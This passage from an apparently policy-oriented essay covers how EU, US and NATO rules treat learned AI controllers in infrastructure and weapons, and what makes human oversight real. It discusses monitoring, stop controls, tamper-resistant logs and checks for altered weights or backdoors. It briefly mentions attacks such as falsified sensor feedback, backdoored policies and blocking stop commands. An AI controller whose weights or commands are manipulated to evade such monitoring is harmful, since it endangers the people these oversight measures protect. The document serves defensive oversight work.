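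These duties apply to only some learned controllers. AI safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity count as high-risk. According to the Act's preamble, a component used solely for cybersecurity isn't a safety component, so a manipulation detector might not be high-risk even when the controller it protects is. Cars and aircraft mostly come under separate EU legislation, and lawmakers are meant to take the Act's requirements into account when they update it.

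Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A company that also sold a military drone controller for civilian use would have to comply for the civilian version.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in the water supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

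### What US military rules require

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to weapons with autonomous functions, so a learned controller that only flies an unarmed aircraft is outside its main provisions.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. As DefenseScoop explains, the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that select and attack targets without further input, even if an operator can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

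The directive also requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. This is close to the adaptive testing that a detector needs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original 2012 version listed jamming, spoofing, decoys and supply-chain interference among the possible causes of failure. Operators must have clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions off, but the feedback helps only if the attacker hasn't falsified it too.

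The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and it includes adversarial attacks in its definition of AI incidents. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge. For a learned controller, that would require both contract terms and checks on the weights after delivery.

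Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that making the update quickly could shorten testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a bill that would write the human judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Written rules also don't guarantee that anyone will monitor a system after deployment, and a detector is of little use if nobody has the job of responding to it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone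 would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

The *Summary of the NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) commits the allies to protecting their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage, and to being able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It doesn't specify how to test whether they have met either commitment.

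### Real control or the appearance of it

The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, calls for effective human supervision and for people to be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. One moral argument for this is that a person should be responsible when a weapon kills someone. A practical argument is that a person may know facts that the designers never gave the controller, such as that a school lies next to the target, and may notice an attack that no detector was built to find.

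Others argue that requirements for human oversight often fail. Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. The requirement can then make a faulty system seem acceptable. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

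A fatal error in the Iraq war supports the critics. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery received no identification signal from it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. A human decided to fire, but almost everything that person knew came from the equipment that had misclassified the aircraft. The cause was accidental, but an attacker who falsified the same data could put an operator in the same position.

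A US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. At UN talks on autonomous weapons, US and Russian delegations secured the removal of a draft requirement that a person verify each AI-selected target, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites the Washington Post.

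Slow human reactions are a good reason not to rely on a person for protection within the first few seconds, but a much weaker reason to let a weapon choose its own targets. Many military attacks leave minutes or hours to choose a target, and a manipulated controller can choose the wrong one faster than a person can. The need for speed is the strongest reason to let a weapon choose when it is defending against incoming missiles, because waiting may mean being hit.

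Measurement can settle much of the disagreement. Green proposes that before agencies rely on a type of oversight, they show evidence that people can perform it. For a learned controller, this could mean attacking it in a simulator without warning the supervisors, then recording how many intervene in time and how often they interrupt runs with no attack. A stop control that fails this test may still be worth keeping for slower attacks, but a safety case shouldn't count it as protection against fast ones. The stop control also needs its own connection to the machine, since an attacker who controls the ordinary link could block the stop command.

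### Work that suits people

People can oversee a controller better when they have time and information from outside the control loop, as they do when choosing an alarm threshold before the system goes into use. An algorithm can calculate how many false alarms a threshold will produce, but the people accountable for the consequences should decide how many needless landings are acceptable to prevent one crash over a crowd.

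Deciding when to return control after a fallback is another. Let *L* be the hourly cost of running on the fallback, *T* the hours needed to investigate, *M* the damage if an attack is still under way, and *p* the probability that it is. If the investigation would reveal any attack, returning control immediately is worthwhile only when

p · M < L · T

Suppose a chemical plant loses $500 an hour while running on its fallback, an investigation takes eight hours, and an attack could do $2 million of damage. Investigating would cost $4,000, so the operator should stay on the fallback and investigate unless *p*, the probability that the alarm is real, is below 0.2 percent. If one in 450 of the detector's alarms is real, *p* is 0.22 percent, which just about justifies the delay. During those eight hours, a technician can read a gauge by hand and compare the fingerprint of the installed weights with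 that of the tested version.

Investigators can also examine logs that a supervisor has no time to read. They can feed the recorded observations to a trusted copy of the policy and compare its actions with the recorded ones. If the actions differ, someone may have changed the weights or the commands. If they match, the policy worked as supplied, and investigators should look for false observations or a backdoor that was there from the start. If the policy chooses its actions at random, the log must also include the random numbers it used for the comparison to be exact.

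The log must be stored where an attacker can't rewrite it and kept long enough to cover a slow attack. The AI Act generally requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Stuxnet operated for longer than that before anyone identified it, so plant operators have good reason to keep logs for years if an attacker could slowly wear out their equipment.
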